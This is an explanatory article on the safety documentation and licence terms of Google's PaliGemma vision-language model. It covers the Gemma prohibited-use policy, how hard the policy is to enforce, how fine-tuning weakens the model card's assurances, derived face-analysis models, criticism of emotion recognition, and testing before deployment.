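Google released PaliGemma for other developers to retrain, so most of the harm it could do depends on what they build. The model card lists intended uses and gives developers some advice. The model's licence, the Gemma terms, adds a list of prohibitions.

### Intended uses and limitations

Google lists the uses it had in mind when it trained PaliGemma. Most involve fine-tuning the model for a single task, such as captioning short videos, reading text or outlining objects. Some are specific to a field, such as answering questions about satellite images, describing the buttons on a screen, or answering blind people's questions about photographs. The list also includes research on vision-language models. Google notes that the list is incomplete, so a use isn't forbidden just because it's missing.

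Google writes that PaliGemma inherits most of its limitations from Gemma. PaliGemma may make false statements, miss sarcasm, lack common sense or struggle with open-ended requests, and it handles one question at a time rather than a conversation. Nearly every language model of 2024 had most of these faults. Google doesn't warn about problems specific to pictures, such as blurred photographs or misread faces.

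Such a warning would have mattered most for blind users. On VizWiz, a test made from blind people's questions about their own photographs, PaliGemma scored 73.7% at 224 pixels and 75.5% at 448. People who can't see the picture can't easily catch a wrong answer, and a mistake about a medicine label could be dangerous. Google includes both the score and the intended use in the card but doesn't connect them.

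### Four risks, mostly for others to manage

Google names four risks in the card:

| Risk | What Google did | What Google asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Filtered WebLI and tested captions of faces | Monitor the model continuously and explore ways to reduce bias |
| Harmful content | Filtered WebLI and ran human evaluations | Be cautious and add safeguards that suit the product |
| Misuse | Published prohibited uses, guidance and a way to report misuse | Follow the policy and educate users |
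| Privacy | Filtered out certain personal information | Follow privacy law and use privacy-preserving techniques |

The table shows more work by Google than the card's list of mitigations does. For bias and harmful content, that list contains only advice, and the card describes Google's own work elsewhere. Privacy is the only risk for which the listed mitigation includes a change Google made to the training data.

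Leaving some safeguards to developers makes sense, because a warehouse tool and a homework helper need different ones. But Google's advice is too general to be much use. It doesn't recommend a measure of bias or suggest a failure rate at which a developer should not release a product. Google knows what its red-teamers tried and where the model failed, and a short account of those failures would have shown developers where to look first.

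Parts of the list also fit a text model better than PaliGemma. The entry on misuse refers to "LLMs" (large language models), which suggests Google carried it over from an earlier card. The privacy entry covers personal information in the training data but doesn't mention the photographs of other people that users will give the model.

### What the Gemma terms require

To download PaliGemma from Google's Hugging Face page, users must log in and accept the licence. The site processes requests immediately, so this step records consent but doesn't screen anyone. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, in the version that applied at PaliGemma's release, are also meant to bind anyone who uses, modifies or shares the model, wherever they got it.

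The terms incorporate Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans using the model for crime, child sexual exploitation, malware, harassment, hatred, deception and pornography, among other things. The policy also bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and inferring sensitive information about them without the permissions the law requires. These two bans are especially relevant to a model that processes photographs.

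Some of the policy's wording is ambiguous. The ban on automated decisions in fields such as employment and housing appears under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so it is unclear whether a company that openly used PaliGemma to screen job applicants would break the rule. The policy also forbids deliberately making the model behave in prohibited ways, with no exception for safety testing. Read literally, this rules out the red-teaming that a careful developer ought to do. Google is unlikely to object to such tests, but a company's lawyers might advise against them because of the wording.

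Developers who share a modified version must write the restrictions into their own licence as an enforceable provision, give recipients a copy of Google's terms, and mark the files they changed. These duties also apply to online services and to separate models trained on PaliGemma's outputs to perform similarly.

If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy, including modified versions. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It offers the model without any warranty and makes users solely responsible for the outputs and for deciding whether the model suits their purpose.

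### Arguments over the licence

Google argued for such terms in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), when it launched the first Gemma models. An open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose, and Google argued that this freedom raises risks when the user is malicious. It wanted to give the weights away while ruling out harmful uses. Google acknowledged that fewer safeguards exist for open models, because tools such as query filters rely on the developer controlling access. It said it therefore held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models when assessing the risk of abuse.

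A company with a legal department will usually avoid uses that the terms prohibit, and Google can cite a breach of the terms when it asks a website to take down a harmful version of the model.

Developers had long objected to terms that were "permissive but controlled", according to the Techstrong.ai article *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4*. Google can update the list of prohibited uses at any time, so a product that complies at launch may not comply a year later. Hugging Face user maxhbr complained in *The license is just gemma but the model card contains a restriction* that one PaliGemma page carried the ordinary Gemma licence but also limited the model to "research purposes only", without defining research.

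Google has since dropped the restrictions for new models. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of banned uses. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the announcement on its open-source blog, Google promises developers that they won't have to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". In a second post, also titled *Gemma 4*, Google attributes the change to user feedback.

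Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to PaliGemma. The current version dates from 1 April 2026, the day before the open-source announcement. It excludes Gemma 4 and keeps the 2024 restrictions for the older models it covers.

As a result, a small model from 2024 has stricter conditions than a much more capable family of models that also accept images and have up to 31 billion parameters. This casts doubt on the idea that the restrictions were an important safeguard. Google may have decided that they stopped little misuse, or that they burdened honest developers too much. It doesn't discuss misuse in its open-source announcement.

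### Enforcement after download

A user can run PaliGemma's weights on a computer with no internet connection, and Google has no built-in switch to disable them. Google can therefore use its power to restrict the model "remotely" only where it, or a company willing to help it, controls the machine or the download page. Google could close an account on its own cloud service, but it couldn't find a copy on a private server or check that someone had deleted it.

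To enforce these terms, Google would first have to learn of a breach and then sue in the courts of Santa Clara County, California. The threat of a lawsuit gives a business with a reputation and assets some reason to comply, but it gives very little to an anonymous fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law.

### Why fine-tuning weakens the card's assurances

A developer who obeys every term can still produce a model that behaves very differently from the one Google tested. Retraining PaliGemma takes only a few hundred examples, and Beyer and colleagues found that 64 were often enough for a prototype. It also takes little expertise, since a standard recipe that varied only the length of training came within 2.5% of the best result on 37 of 43 tasks. Training runs took between 20 minutes and 10 hours on a cluster of Google's chips.

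In these experiments, fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's parameters, so no part of it stayed as Google had tested it. With few examples, scores on one object-outlining task varied by chance between about 10% and 30% from run to run, so two developers with the same data could get noticeably different models.

Beyer and colleagues tested only useful skills, so their results don't show how many examples it would take to teach the model a harmful one. But there is no obvious reason why labelling people by ethnicity should be harder to teach than labelling furniture by style, and Google's tests can't cover behaviour that someone adds later.

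Fine-tuning can remove a chatbot's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but Google describes no such training for PaliGemma. The model therefore probably had little tendency to refuse in the first place.

Robotics is an extreme example. The company Physical Intelligence built π0 (2024), a model that controls robot arms, on PaliGemma. The card doesn't list robot control as an intended use, and testing captions for offensive language doesn't measure whether a robot will burn or otherwise injure someone.

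### FaceScanPaliGemma

Within six months of PaliGemma's release, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) turned it into FaceScanPaliGemma, which labels people's race, gender, age group and emotion from photographs of their faces. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on emotions from 39.8% to 59.4%, but it still mislabelled the emotion on about two faces in five. AlDahoul and colleagues mention surveillance and advertising as uses for this kind of technology.

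The weights are on Hugging Face. AlDahoul and Zaki report in *FaceScanPaliGemma_Gender* that the gender model, which sorts everyone into male or female, is right 95.8% of the time. *FaceScanPaliGemma_Age*, NYUAD-ComNets' page for the age model, gives an accuracy of 80% across five age groups.

Both models were trained on FairFace, the dataset Google used to check PaliGemma's captions for abuse. If Google repeated that check on the gender model, the result would almost certainly be perfect, because Perspective should not flag the word "female" as an insult. The model could pass even if a shop were using it to profile customers without their knowledge.

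Google's intended uses include answering questions about images but not analysing faces. The gender model works by answering the question "what is the gender of the person in the image?", so it is unclear from the card whether Google foresaw this use.

The prohibited-use policy is more helpful, but it doesn't ban face analysis outright. Secretly monitoring people with FaceScanPaliGemma would clearly break it. Inferring someone's race or emotional state breaks it only if the user lacks a permission that the law requires, so whether the policy allows a use could depend on the country.

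The duty to pass on the restrictions also looks weak in practice. The age model's page has a "gemma" licence label, which may satisfy the terms because that licence contains the restrictions. But the only limit written on either that page or the gender model's page is that the model is for "research purposes". The gender model's page also has no step for accepting Google's terms, though its sample code fetches one component from Google's own page, where users have to accept them.

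### The dispute over emotion recognition

Emotion recognition drew public criticism in December 2024, when Google launched PaliGemma 2 and advertised that it could describe the emotions in a scene. The heise online article *Questionable* reported that experts were worried about such easy access to the technology. It added that fine-tuning could apparently extend the ability, and that the same should be possible with other companies' free models.

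Some critics doubted that emotion recognition works at all. CTech's *The myth of AI emotion recognition* cites a 2019 review that found no reliable evidence that facial movements reveal what people feel. People may smile to be polite or scowl when concentrating. Software that infers feelings from expressions could lead airport staff to stop a passenger for looking "fearful", or an employer to deny an "angry" job applicant an interview.

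Bias was another concern. Digital Watch's *Google’s new AI sparks concerns over emotion detection* describes research in which similar models assigned negative emotions more often to some racial groups. Google replied that it had tested PaliGemma 2 extensively for demographic bias, but it gave few details.

Google's published FairFace results for PaliGemma 2 measure how often captions are abusive, so they don't address the criticism. Because "an angry man" isn't an abusive caption, a model could label Black men as angry twice as often as white men and still score well. Testing for this would mean comparing the emotions the model assigns to people from different groups who have similar expressions.

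The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. This is narrower than heise online's report that employers, schools and private individuals may not use it. In other settings the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027.

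The Act separately bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. It also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably covers FaceScanPaliGemma while it remains a research project. An employer who used the emotion model in job interviews, or a shop that sorted its customers with the race model, would probably break the law.

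### Checks before deployment

A developer should start by writing down who will use the product, whose pictures it will process and what happens when its output is wrong. With that description, the developer can check the plan against the Gemma terms and local law, and may rule out some products before training begins.

Developers should test the fine-tuned model on pictures like those real users will send. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 test cases with no failures. Comparing groups of people takes about that many cases for each group. Most small teams can't run that many tests for every kind of harm, so they should start with the failures that would hurt someone most.

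It also helps to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, because a change in behaviour is easier to spot than a fault in one model alone. Some of these prompts should be unrelated to the product, since people will send unrelated images, such as photographs of their children to an app that identifies furniture. If the training data contained names or addresses, the developer should check whether the model repeats them. Developers need to repeat all these tests after each round of training, since the results vary by chance.

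Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit can help with part of this work. When Google launched PaliGemma, Warkentin and colleagues announced that the toolkit had new tools for evaluating safety and filtering harmful content, including the program for comparing two models' answers.

In 2025, Google added ShieldGemma 2, a model that checks photographs and computer-generated pictures for sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. Google Cloud's *Use Gemma open models* recommends it for building safer datasets and models. A developer could use it to clean training pictures or screen user uploads, and it might catch the photograph of a murder victim that would have passed WebLI's text filters. But it doesn't check the text that PaliGemma produces, and an ordinary portrait that someone wanted to label by race would fall outside its categories.
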